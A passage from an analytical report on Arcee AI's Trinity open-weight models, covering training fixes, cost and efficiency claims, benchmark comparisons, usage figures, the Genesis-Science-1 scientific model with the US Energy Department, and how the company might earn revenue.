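- It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in much of the model, which is slower but more precise.
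- It added a penalty, called z-loss, to stop the model's raw output scores from growing too large.
- It added a second penalty for using experts unevenly within a single stretch of text.
- It doubled the number of layers without experts from three to six.
- It stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents that happened to be in the same stretch of text.

The next run was stable. The Decoder described the old balancing rule as the root cause of the failures, but Sirovatka and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis and say they had no time to test the changes separately. One of the changes, the z-loss, can't have caused the initial recovery, because a bug had set its strength to zero and Arcee only got it working partway through the run. The other five changes remain possible explanations, alone or in combination.

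The evidence is better for a seventh change, which Arcee made before the last phase of training. Its data loader had been feeding long documents into the model piece by piece, so a single document could take up too much of several batches in a row. The new loader draws pieces at random from a large pool of open documents. This reduced the unevenness within batches by 46% in a small controlled experiment. In the real run, the unevenness fell by a factor of about four, though the mix of data changed at the same time.

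The final training run had no loss spikes, but the runs before it had collapsed. Accounts of the project tend to mention only the successful run. In a promotional article about Arcee, for example, NVIDIA says the work proved that such models can scale reliably without spikes in training loss.

### "The most efficient lab in the world"

McQuade told Garfinkle that Arcee can "comfortably say" it is the most efficient lab in the world. The figures that the press usually sets beside Arcee's $20 million measure different things:

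| Model | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee's four models | $20 million | Whole programme |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Under $6 million | GPU time for the official training of one model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Only the reasoning training added to V3 |
| Llama 4 | Over $300 million | Unclear; an estimate by a venture fund |

DeepSeek's report on V3 excludes earlier research and experiments from its "under $6 million" figure, and DeepSeek has not published a total that includes salaries. The comparable figure for Arcee is therefore the $3.7 million to $8.0 million estimated here for its final run. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the six-FLOP rule is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.5 times as much as Trinity Large. DeepSeek therefore paid less than $1.8 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with an estimated $2.8 million to $6.1 million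 for Arcee. DeepSeek also trained V3 a year earlier, on older chips.

This comparison is rough because both sides use assumed rental prices. It also measures only how cheaply each company bought computation. A lab can also be efficient by getting a better model from the same computation, which Trinity's sparse design is meant to do. Whether it succeeded has to be judged from the benchmark results.

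The Llama 4 figure, which Forbes Croatia attributes to the fund Innovation Endeavors, is even harder to use. Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 times as much computation as training Trinity Large. At Arcee's estimated prices, that would cost $6 million to $14 million. An estimate of more than $300 million must include far more than that training run, perhaps the other Llama 4 models, experiments and staff. If it covers Meta's whole programme, it is comparable to Arcee's figure and 15 times as large. But Meta was also building models that handle images, which Trinity can't do, and a much larger model, Behemoth.

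Arcee probably spent far less than Meta did on a model of similar size. Its claim to be the most efficient lab in the world is unproven, and it does worse than DeepSeek in the one comparison between them that is close to like for like.

### The advantage of starting late

Arcee also avoided many costs by using methods from other labs, which had paid for the experiments that failed as well as the ones they published. Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing an architecture, mostly by looking for published methods that a reputable lab had tested or already used. The basic expert design, the original balancing rule and the penalty for uneven routing within a text came from DeepSeek. A change to attention that makes training more stable came from Alibaba's Qwen team, and Arcee built its training software on the open-source TorchTitan.

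The $20 million seems to be largely the price of following a recipe, and it is probably a poor guide to what Arcee would need to spend to get ahead of the companies it learned from. The achievement still wasn't trivial, since any startup could read the same papers but few trained a 400-billion-parameter model. The recipe also failed at first when Arcee made the model sparser, and the team had to work out its own fix. Arcee then published SMEBU and the new data loader, so the next late entrant can start from those.

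The cost of a successful project also doesn't reflect the risk of failure. Arcee admitted in its launch post that success had not been guaranteed and that it did not have "infinite retries". If such a project had a 50% chance of success and every failure cost as much as a success, a company would spend an average of $40 million to get one good model, more than the $30 million Arcee had.

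## How Arcee's models compare with other open models

Garfinkle reported that Arcee's models had performed on par with Mistral's and with Chinese ones. People in the field would call such models "competitive", which can mean four quite different things:

- Best for its size: no open-weight model with a similar number of parameters does better.
- Best American open model: any open-weight model that does better comes from another country.
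- Level with the best open model of any size, from anywhere.
- Level with the best closed model.

The evidence supports only a weak version of the claim about size, and only for early 2026. In Arcee's tests, the pretrained Trinity Large did about as well as a Chinese model with two and a half times as many active parameters. Trinity may have been the best American open model in April, but Arcee published no comparison that could show this, and by autumn it almost certainly no longer was. Trinity never matched the best open or closed models overall, though it beat some of them at customer service and office tasks.

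### The base model and GLM-4.5

Sirovatka and colleagues tested Trinity Large Base, the model at the end of pretraining, on ten standard benchmarks. A base model only continues text, so testers usually place a few solved questions before the real one to show it what an answer looks like.

| Test | What the model has to do | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Write short Python programs that pass automatic checks | Not stated | 88.6% |
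| Minerva MATH500 | Solve competition mathematics problems | Not stated | 65.2% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | 5 | 90.1% |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to | 5 | 80.8% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 82.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with up to ten options | 5 | 66.0% |
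| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 5 | 83.3% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 0 | 65.4% |
| BBH | Solve assorted logic and language puzzles | "Few" | 65.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options | 5 | 43.9% |

These scores are hard to interpret without other models' scores for comparison. Sirovatka and colleagues chart the other base models' scores but discuss only one of those models by name, GLM-4.5 Base, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). They call Trinity's scores "competitive" with it but don't say how close scores must be to count as competitive.

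GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to Featherless, a company that hosts open models. Trinity Large has 400 billion, 13 billion of them active. If the two models are about equal in quality, Trinity needs only about 40% as much computation per token, which is what Arcee wanted from its sparse design. Trinity doesn't save any memory, because it is slightly larger in total. Z.ai had released GLM-4.5 the previous July, so Arcee was matching a model already six months old.

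Trinity Large did well on a test in which a model must find one of several labelled facts hidden in a long document. It scored 0.994 out of 1 at 256,000 tokens, the longest text Arcee had trained it on, and 0.976 at twice that length. At a million tokens, its score fell to 0.42.

### The reasoning model in April 2026

Arcee's reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, does much better on some of the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, the base model scored 43.9%, the lightly post-trained Preview 63.3% and the reasoning model 76.3%. On AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition for strong American high school students, Preview scored 24.4% and the reasoning model 96.3%. So Preview scored low in mathematics mostly because Arcee had postponed the rest of its post-training.

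Atkins compared the reasoning model with three Chinese open-weight models (Z.ai's GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5) and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading closed model. The table shows the highest score among the three Chinese models on each test.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trinity | Best Chinese model | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Airline | Handle an airline's customers within its rules | 88.0 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
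| Tau2-Telecom | Help phone customers fix technical faults | 94.7 | 98.2 | 92.1 |
| PinchBench | Do office and coding jobs through OpenClaw, an agent program | 91.9 | 89.8 | 93.3 |
| BFCL v4 | Call software functions with the right inputs | 70.1 | 70.8 | 77.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source Python projects | 63.2 | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| AIME25 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 96.3 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
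| IFBench | Follow unusual instructions exactly | 52.3 | 75.7 | 53.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 76.3 | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard exam questions | 83.4 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

Trinity ranked first among the five models only on Tau2-Airline. That test has just 50 tasks, so its six-point lead over Opus is a difference of three tasks. Trinity came last on IFBench, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench result is hard to dismiss because Arcee ran all five models in the same harness, the program that lets a model read files and run commands. Trinity beat GLM-5 on three tests and lost to it on six.

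Arcee's summary overstates the results in the table. Arcee calls its 94.7% on the Tau2 benchmark state of the art, but that score is for Tau2-Telecom, only one part of the benchmark, and GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 both scored higher on that part.

Arcee also called the model the strongest open model ever released outside China. Data Phoenix thought the claim seemed to rest on this comparison, but the comparison cannot support it because every open-weight rival in the table is Chinese. The claim could still have been true, since there was little competition outside China. In January, VentureBeat had named only OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models in 2025, alongside Arcee as filling the gap that Meta left. But Google released its Gemma 4 open models shortly before Trinity-Large-Thinking, as The Decoder noted. Arcee's table includes neither Gemma nor gpt-oss.

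Independent testing broadly confirmed Arcee's individual scores but rated the model less favorably overall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. Design for Online's *Arcee AI* (2026), a directory entry from May that reproduces the company's figures, lists Trinity at 75.2% on GPQA Diamond, about a point below Arcee's own result. Trinity scored 31.9 on the overall index. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the best open models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, at 54 and the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 60. If the index did not change in those two weeks, Trinity was about 22 points behind the best open models, which were only 6 points behind the best closed one.

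Those leaders came out in late April, after Trinity, so timing explains part of the gap. New models appear quickly in this market. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviewed ten open-weight releases from the three weeks that began with Trinity Large on 27 January. Kimi K2.5 came out the same day.

### Where Trinity stands in late 2026

By 10 October, Trinity-Large-Thinking's score on the Intelligence Index was 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *Arcee AI*. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests with harder ones, not because the model had got worse. Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared.

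Raschka explains that the current version, 5.0, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The knowledge-work tests include long office assignments, the coding tests include work on real software projects, and the general tests penalise a model for making up answers. Mistral Large 4, for example, scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, and its overall score is their average, 26.

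Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models from 17 November, has no score for Trinity. These are its scores for some current models:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
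| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba (China) | 27 billion | all | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection (US) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (US) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

Trinity would probably score no higher than 11 on this version. Artificial Analysis dropped three of the older tests, on scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and real-world work tasks, and kept only the hard part of a fourth, on physics. An 11 would put Trinity below every model in the table, including all three American ones. Thinking Machines, a San Francisco startup, would be furthest ahead of Arcee, with a model that has only slightly more active parameters than Trinity.

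The claim that Trinity is the best model for its size would also be wrong. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL does about as much computation per token as Trinity and needs less than a third of the memory. Qwen3.8 27B needs about a fifteenth of Trinity's memory, though it does twice the computation per token because it uses all its parameters.

Reflection's comparison also suggests that Trinity has fallen behind. The company says Beam, which it released in October, does about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. GLM-5.2 is a successor to GLM-5, which beat Trinity on six of nine tests in April.

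The table omits Poolside, which makes coding models called Laguna. Poolside's *Laguna M.1* reports 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified for a model with 225 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. That is 11 points above Trinity's score, but Poolside tested its model in a different harness, which could account for some of the difference. The newer Laguna S 2.1, released in July, has only 8 billion active parameters and can run on a single desktop machine. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1* reports that the model scored just over 70% on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. Even so, Poolside said the model was "not yet at the frontier".

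The best open-weight models have become useful for work that customers used to buy from closed developers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Trinity's results do not suggest that it belongs in that group.

Trinity has an advantage in speed. Arcee tested it against DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.5, with all the models at 8-bit precision on the same server of eight Nvidia H200 chips. According to Neurohive's summary of the result, Trinity was roughly two to three times as fast as models of comparable size. In October, Artificial Analysis measured 347 tokens per second for Trinity, compared with the 300 it later recorded for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 257 for Beam. These speeds depend on the hosting company's chips and how busy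 they are, as well as on the model. Speed is useful to customers who run many simple agent tasks, as long as the model gets the tasks right.

Arcee does not seem to have released a new model since the funding round. Trinity-Large-Thinking was its only model on Artificial Analysis' list in October, though the list leaves out Nano and Mini and could have missed another small model. Newer models had already overtaken Trinity-Large-Thinking, released in April, when investors valued Arcee at $1 billion in September. The investors were presumably paying for what they expected the team to build next.

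### The target: GLM Flash

McQuade told Garfinkle, "We're not chasing [Poolside's] Laguna. We're chasing [Beijing-based Z.ai's] GLM Flash." He did not say which version. Z.ai uses the name Flash for the smaller, cheaper models in its GLM series, and the current one is GLM-5.3-Flash.

GLM-5.3-Flash is an obvious model for Arcee to measure itself against because it is close in size to Trinity Large. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion for each token, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. By the six-FLOP rule, training a similar model would take about 1.4 times as much computation per token as training Trinity Large did. Arcee can now afford that with the reported $150 million or more from its Series B, so the difficulty lies in the data, design and post-training.

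Trinity handles only text, while GLM-5.3-Flash also accepts images, videos and scanned documents, as TechNode reported. Z.ai combined two substitutes for full attention in GLM-5.3-Flash that require less computation. In sparse attention, each token is compared with only a selection of earlier ones. In linear attention, the model keeps a running summary of the text, so the computation grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square.

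No published test includes both Trinity and GLM-5.3-Flash, so they can only be compared indirectly. Trinity did worse than GLM-5 on most of Arcee's own tests in April. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2 and says GLM-5.3-Flash is better than that. If Z.ai is right, Arcee is at least two updates behind. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February and had reached GLM-5.3 by August.

GLM-5.3-Flash is near the top of the Progress Index, a second scale from Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates ability from which questions a candidate gets right and how hard those questions are. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gave GLM-5.3-Flash 319 on 20 November, against 323 for the full GLM-5.3 and 341 for the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It does not list Trinity. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 320 with 180 billion total parameters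 and 6 billion active, both less than half of Trinity's, so Arcee could match GLM-5.3-Flash and still not have the best model for its size.

McQuade was right to treat Laguna as the easier target. Z.ai's results on Hugging Face include a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with just over 70% for Laguna S 2.1. Developers may have run the test under different conditions, but 14 points is a large gap. By choosing that target, though, McQuade conceded that Arcee's models were not yet on par with the best Chinese ones. Arcee also hasn't published any result that puts it ahead of Laguna.

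### How much people use the models

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. Trinity-Large-Preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens there in its first two months, or about 56 billion a day, according to The Decoder. Arcee said this made it one of the most-used open models in the United States on the platform.

A token count measures how much text a model processes, not how many people use it. Agents inflate the count because they usually send the model the whole history of a task again at every step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and adds 2,000 tokens at each step. The model then processes about 3 million tokens, although the task contains only about 110,000 tokens of different text. At that rate, 3.37 trillion tokens would cover 1.1 million tasks, or about 19,000 a day. The same total would cover 1.7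 billion short exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. Arcee has not said how much of the total came from agents.

The total also does not separate paid use from free use. Design for Online lists a free version of Trinity-Large-Thinking alongside the paid one. When a model is free, developers try it out of curiosity, leave experiments running and give it bulk work they would never pay for. Many then move to the next free model. A trillion free tokens shows that the model was good enough to try, but not that anyone would pay to use it.

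In early September 2026, about a week before Arcee announced the round, Hugging Face's page for Trinity-Large-Thinking showed 3,978 downloads of the weights over the previous month. Poolside's Laguna XS.2 had reached about 219,000 downloads by June, according to LabIndex, a directory of AI models. The comparison is unfair to Arcee, since the Poolside figure seems to be a running total and Laguna XS.2 is a much smaller model. It has 33 billion parameters, few enough for a good home computer, while Trinity-Large-Thinking has 400 billion, which hardly anyone can run at home.

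Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A bank that downloads the model once and serves it to 10,000 employees adds one to the count, while an automated test that downloads the files every night adds 30 in a month. Compressed copies posted by other people have separate counts. Free access to a hosted version also reduces downloads, because a developer who can use the model online for free has little reason to set up a server. The free offer that raised Trinity's token count may therefore have lowered its download count, and neither number measures how many companies depend on the model.

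## What the new money is meant to pay for

Arcee has described its plans for the Series B money only in general terms. Garfinkle listed three uses: new open-weight models, new products, and a larger partnership with the US Department of Energy. She did not say how much would go to each.

Before the round, Mint reported that Arcee planned to use the money to build larger and more capable models. In January its target was a model with more than a trillion parameters, two and a half times the size of Trinity Large. Forbes Croatia also reported before the round that Arcee had told potential investors about a platform where customers could keep training its open models on their own private data. That platform is probably one of the products, though Arcee has not confirmed this since the round.

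The work with the Energy Department centres on Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), the scientific model Arcee announced in July. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the next generation of Trinity. Spending on new models therefore overlaps with spending on the partnership, and Arcee may be able to use one pretraining run for both.

### Genesis-Science-1

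GS1 is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The programme's goal is to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department leads the programme, with its 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers.

Arcee and the department want GS1 to carry out long scientific computing tasks and leave a record that another researcher can check. In the joint announcement of July 2026, Arcee AI (2026) gave the example of a researcher who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory run logs. The researcher has to decide which result to trust, what to test next and when to start again. Ordinary benchmark questions, which have one correct answer, give a model little practice at these decisions.

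Arcee plans to train GS1 in "workbenches", reconstructions of real research jobs. Each will contain a job's code, data, tools, documentation, logs and partial results, along with the points where it failed. The first workbenches will cover modernising supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems.

Arcee has not published its training method, but the project has asked contributors for scoring rubrics, "verifiers" (programs that check outcomes) and tasks for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Suppose a workbench holds an old heat-flow simulation that crashed halfway. The model might read the logs, find the fault, rewrite the code, restart from the last saved point and report what the results imply. A verifier could confirm that the new code gives the same numbers as the old code on a known case.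 It could not easily check whether the report's conclusion follows from the results, so the project also needs scientists to grade the work.

The second part of GS1 is a "governed execution system", the software that runs tools on the model's behalf. It will work as follows:

- Approved tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a faulty or harmful command can reach.
- The system saves progress at checkpoints and manages retries, so a long job can resume after a failure.
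- It records the prompts, tool calls, code changes, datasets and conclusions of each run.
- People approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources. GS1 gets no blanket access to the department's systems.

These controls are separate from the weights. According to the joint announcement, a laboratory that downloads GS1 will still have to set up and enforce its own. The planned release consists of the weights, a technical report, and public examples of workbenches and demonstrations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the same list, which does not include the training data or the execution system.

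### Who supplies what

| Party | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Arcee | Computing, preparation of the training data, pretraining, post-training, workbenches, execution system, release |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Scientific material that has passed a release review, representative tasks, design of the evaluations, validation of the results |
| Outside contributors | Data, training tasks, tests and expert reviewers, possibly extra computing |

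On 7 August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) widened the project into the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with GS1 as its first model. The initiative invites other organisations to provide open-weight models, data and help with post-training. According to its website, the initiative was accepting more partners in September but still listed only Arcee.

Universities, companies and laboratories can apply through a website hosted by Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The first deadline was originally 6 August, only two weeks after the announcement. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) later moved it back by eight days:

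| Contribution | Apply by | Deliver by |
|---|---|---|
| Text, code and data for pretraining | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Examples, tasks and tests for post-training | 25 August 2026 | 14 September 2026 |

The department expects further deadlines every three months. Applicants first send only a description of their material and the terms on which they would share it. Reviewers then consider the material's scientific fit, rights and technical feasibility, and whether experts and evaluations are ready, before making a final selection. Successful contributors keep ownership of their material, get early access to GS1 for evaluation and receive credit in the technical report.

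Two weeks is very little time to clear a large scientific dataset for release, so the first round probably favoured organisations with material already prepared. Data from a November round would have arrived too late to pretrain a model due in 2026, but it could still help with post-training or later models.

### Whether the government is paying

The joint announcement says Arcee is responsible for the computing, usually the largest expense in building a model, and "will secure the compute". A day earlier, Arcee wrote that it "has secured" it. The company was still talking to others that could add training or evaluation capacity.

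At that point Arcee had not announced the Series B. After Trinity, it had perhaps $10 million left of the $30 million it had in 2025, not counting the extra post-training or any new revenue. That would not have paid for a trillion-parameter training run in advance. Arcee more likely had a reservation that depended on the new funding, or a supplier willing to wait for payment or contribute chips.

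The GS1 announcements mention no federal grant, contract or computer time for Arcee, although the government has suitable machines. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's supercomputing centre, describes how the Aurora supercomputer supports research for the mission, and Argonne is building further systems with Nvidia and Oracle. The known federal contribution is the laboratories' data and their scientists' working hours, which could be valuable but do not pay for chips.

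Federal money for the Genesis Mission has gone mostly to national laboratories. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported $320 million of awards in December 2025, largely for projects at those laboratories. Companies have pledged a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Arcee has likewise promised to find the computing for GS1.

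By late November 2026 the mission was short of money. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs it, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. But Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027, and the department was running on a temporary extension due to expire on 11 December. Gil also disputed reports that his office had diverted other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A large federal payment to Arcee looked unlikely in the near term.

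"Growing the partnership" therefore probably means spending investors' money on it. In return, Arcee gets research tasks that are hard to obtain elsewhere, scientists to judge its models, and a prominent institution to show other customers. Its access to the laboratories is not exclusive, however. Reflection AI, a better-funded American developer of open-weight models, agreed in May to serve as the AI model provider at the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection will also be able to download GS1.

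Arcee promised to release GS1 by the end of 2026. As of early December, it does not seem to have released the model, or to have reported any training progress since the funding round. FedScoop's account of the mission's first year does not mention GS1. This lack of news is weak evidence of a delay, since developers often say little until a model is ready, but Arcee had less than four weeks left to meet its deadline.

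### What $150 million buys

Arcee has not published a budget for its next model. The following example assumes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. The active share is about the same as in Trinity Large. By the six-FLOP rule, pretraining would take:

6 × 32 billion active parameters × 25 trillion tokens = 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 3.6 times as much computation as Trinity Large needed. If Arcee used its chips as efficiently as before, the run would take about 5.9 million chip-hours on Nvidia B300s.

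The price of those hours is uncertain, and Arcee would be renting in a much tighter market than in 2025. A reasonable range is from $4.95 an hour, the top of the spring 2026 index for the similar B200, to $7.10, the cheapest on-demand price for a B300 in October. At those prices, the final run would cost $29 million to $42 million.

The general formula is:

cost = 6 × N × D × r / (3,600 × U × P)

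N is the number of active parameters, D the number of tokens and r the hourly price of a chip. P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Doubling the active parameters or the tokens doubles the cost, while doubling utilisation halves it. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Chip-hours | Cost at $4.95 | Cost at $7.10 |
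|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 32 billion active, 25 trillion tokens, 10% utilisation | 5.9 million | $29 million | $42 million |
| 18 billion active, as in GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.3 million | $16 million | $23 million |
| 104 billion active, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19.1 million | $94 million | $135 million |
| 17 trillion tokens | 4.0 million | $20 million | $28 million |
| 40 trillion tokens | 9.4 million | $47 million | $67 million |
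| 20% utilisation | 2.9 million | $15 million | $21 million |
| 5% utilisation | 11.7 million | $58 million | $83 million |

The total of 1 trillion parameters is not in the formula, but it affects utilisation because Arcee would have to spread a larger model over more chips, which would then spend more time exchanging data. But better software for the B300 could raise utilisation well above 10%.

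The final training run is also only part of the cost. The next table shows the estimated cost of building one such model and operating for a year. All the inputs are assumptions, scaled where possible from the estimates for Trinity.

| Item | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | $29 million | $42 million |
| Failed runs and test models | $9 million | $42 million |
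| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | $10 million | $42 million |
| Training data | $5 million | $10 million |
| Staff | $9 million | $30 million |
| Serving the model to users | $8 million | $11 million |
| Total | $70 million | $177 million |

The lower estimate adds 30% to the cost of the final run to cover failed runs. Ten lost days would have added roughly the same share to the cost of training Trinity Large. The higher estimate assumes that Arcee spends as much on failures and experiments as on the successful run.

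The lower figure for post-training takes the chip-hours Arcee used on Trinity-Large-Thinking (1,152 H100s for two months) and scales them up in proportion to active parameters. The higher figure assumes that post-training costs as much as pretraining. GS1 could easily be near the top of this range, because a model learning to run simulations needs many attempts at each task, each attempt may take hours, and expensive chips may sit idle while a simulation finishes.

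Both data estimates scale up the cost of generating Trinity's synthetic text, and the higher one also doubles it to allow for suppliers' fees. The staff estimates range from the current 30 people at $300,000 a year each to 60 people at $500,000.

Serving costs depend on how popular the model is. The estimates assume the traffic that Trinity-Large-Preview had on OpenRouter, about 56 billion tokens a day. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. At the speed of the Trinity training run, that traffic would require about 180 B300s running all year. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the cost could be higher, although paying customers would cover some of it.

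Arcee's $150 million would cover two such models at the lower estimate but not quite one at the higher. A simpler calculation, multiplying the whole $20 million Trinity budget by 3.6, gives $72 million, which is close to the lower estimate. In January, Arcee was seeking more than $200 million with the goal of building a trillion-parameter model, which also suggests that such a model costs far more than its final run.

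Arcee used 2,048 B300 chips for Trinity Large. Renting that many continuously would cost $7.4 million to $10.6 million a month. At that rate, $150 million would cover the chips and the present staff for 13 to 18 months, or for less than five months if Arcee rented four times as many chips.

Arcee would struggle to meet its schedule for GS1 with the smaller cluster. The example run would take four months on 2,048 chips. If it had started on 28 August, when the first outside pretraining data was due, it would have ended just after Christmas, leaving almost no time for post-training before the end of 2026. To release GS1 by then, Arcee would have needed more chips, a shorter run or an earlier start. An earlier start is plausible because GS1 builds on the next Trinity model, and Arcee could add the scientific data late in pretraining.

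### Whether the sum is too small

Arcee's rivals have much more to spend. Reflection has signed billion-dollar computing deals with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to Business Standard. At $4.95 an hour, $1 billion would pay for the example's final run 34 times. Richer companies can test more designs, recover from more failures and train several models at once, so they are more likely to find improvements that a small company cannot afford to look for.

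Sparse models and published methods have made training much cheaper, which lets Arcee compete at all, but they do not offset its rivals' larger budgets. Without sparsity, the example's final run would cost at least $900 million, and published methods spare Arcee many experiments. However, Reflection's Beam and the leading Chinese models are sparse too, and their developers can read the same papers, including Arcee's.

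However, more money has not guaranteed a better model. Reflection had raised more than $2 billion before it released Beam, which still scored well below Chinese models of similar size in November. Arcee's target, GLM Flash, is fairly modest. A final training run for a model with as many active parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash would cost $16 million to $23 million. Scaling up the full Trinity budget in the same way gives about $41 million, so the round could fund three attempts. That estimate may be optimistic if Z.ai used its larger models to help train the Flash version, because Arcee would then need to build a comparable teacher model or use someone else's.

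The new money also makes a failed training run less dangerous than it was in 2025. If a run on 2,048 B300s collapsed after a month, Arcee would lose $7 million to $11 million, or 5% to 7% of the round, and it could afford several such losses.

The $150 million looks sufficient to train a trillion-parameter model and make a serious attempt to catch GLM Flash. It is too little to match the training compute of the largest open models, since a final training run with as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro would use most of it. Keeping pace may be harder than catching up once. Z.ai went from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3 in about six months, while Arcee's new money would pay for one or two large models. After that, Arcee would need substantial revenue or another funding round.

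## How a company can earn money from models it gives away

Arcee will eventually need revenue from customers to replace its investors' money, but its licence lets anyone run Trinity and sell access without paying Arcee. A rival host doesn't have to recover the cost of training the model, so it can make a profit at a price that would never cover Arcee's training costs. If several hosts compete for the same customers, they will cut prices to near the cost of running the servers.

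That cost depends heavily on how busy the servers are. If a server rents for r dollars an hour and writes s tokens a second for all its users together:

cost per million tokens = r × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × s)

Suppose a server with eight chips costs $40 an hour and can generate 20,000 tokens a second. Each million tokens would cost $0.56 if the server were fully used and $1.11 if it were half used. Arcee's most recent price for Trinity-Large-Thinking was $0.80 per million output tokens, so on these invented server figures it would make $0.24 per million at full use and lose money at half use. At that $0.24 margin, and ignoring what it charges for input, Arcee would have to sell about 83 trillion output tokens to recover the $20 million it spent on its first four models. If competition from a rival forced Arcee to charge $0.60, it would have to sell about 500 trillion.

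Arcee has more or less ruled out putting a stricter licence on its next models and charging large companies to use them. McQuade said Arcee exists because the United States needs a "permanently open" alternative (Bort, 2026, *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*, TechCrunch). Arcee therefore has to sell something that a rival cannot get by downloading the weights.

### Selling access to Trinity

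The obvious product is a paid API, which lets customers send text to a model on Arcee's servers and pay by the token. Other companies sold the same service. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, offered Trinity-Large-Thinking for about $0.90 per million output tokens, according to daily.dev's *Run advanced reasoning on DigitalOcean with Arcee AI's Trinity Large Thinking*. On OpenRouter, Arcee competed for a time with a host called Parasail. OpenRouter's *Trinity Large Thinking* listed one offer at $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.85 per million output tokens, and another at $0.25 and $0.80. The second matches the prices in Arcee AI's *Arcee Open Models API*, so the first was presumably Parasail's. The first offer was cheaper for any request with at least twice as much input as output, which includes most work by agents.

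Arcee has few advantages over a rival host here. It knows the model better and can probably fix faults sooner, but a developer on OpenRouter can switch hosts without changing anything else.

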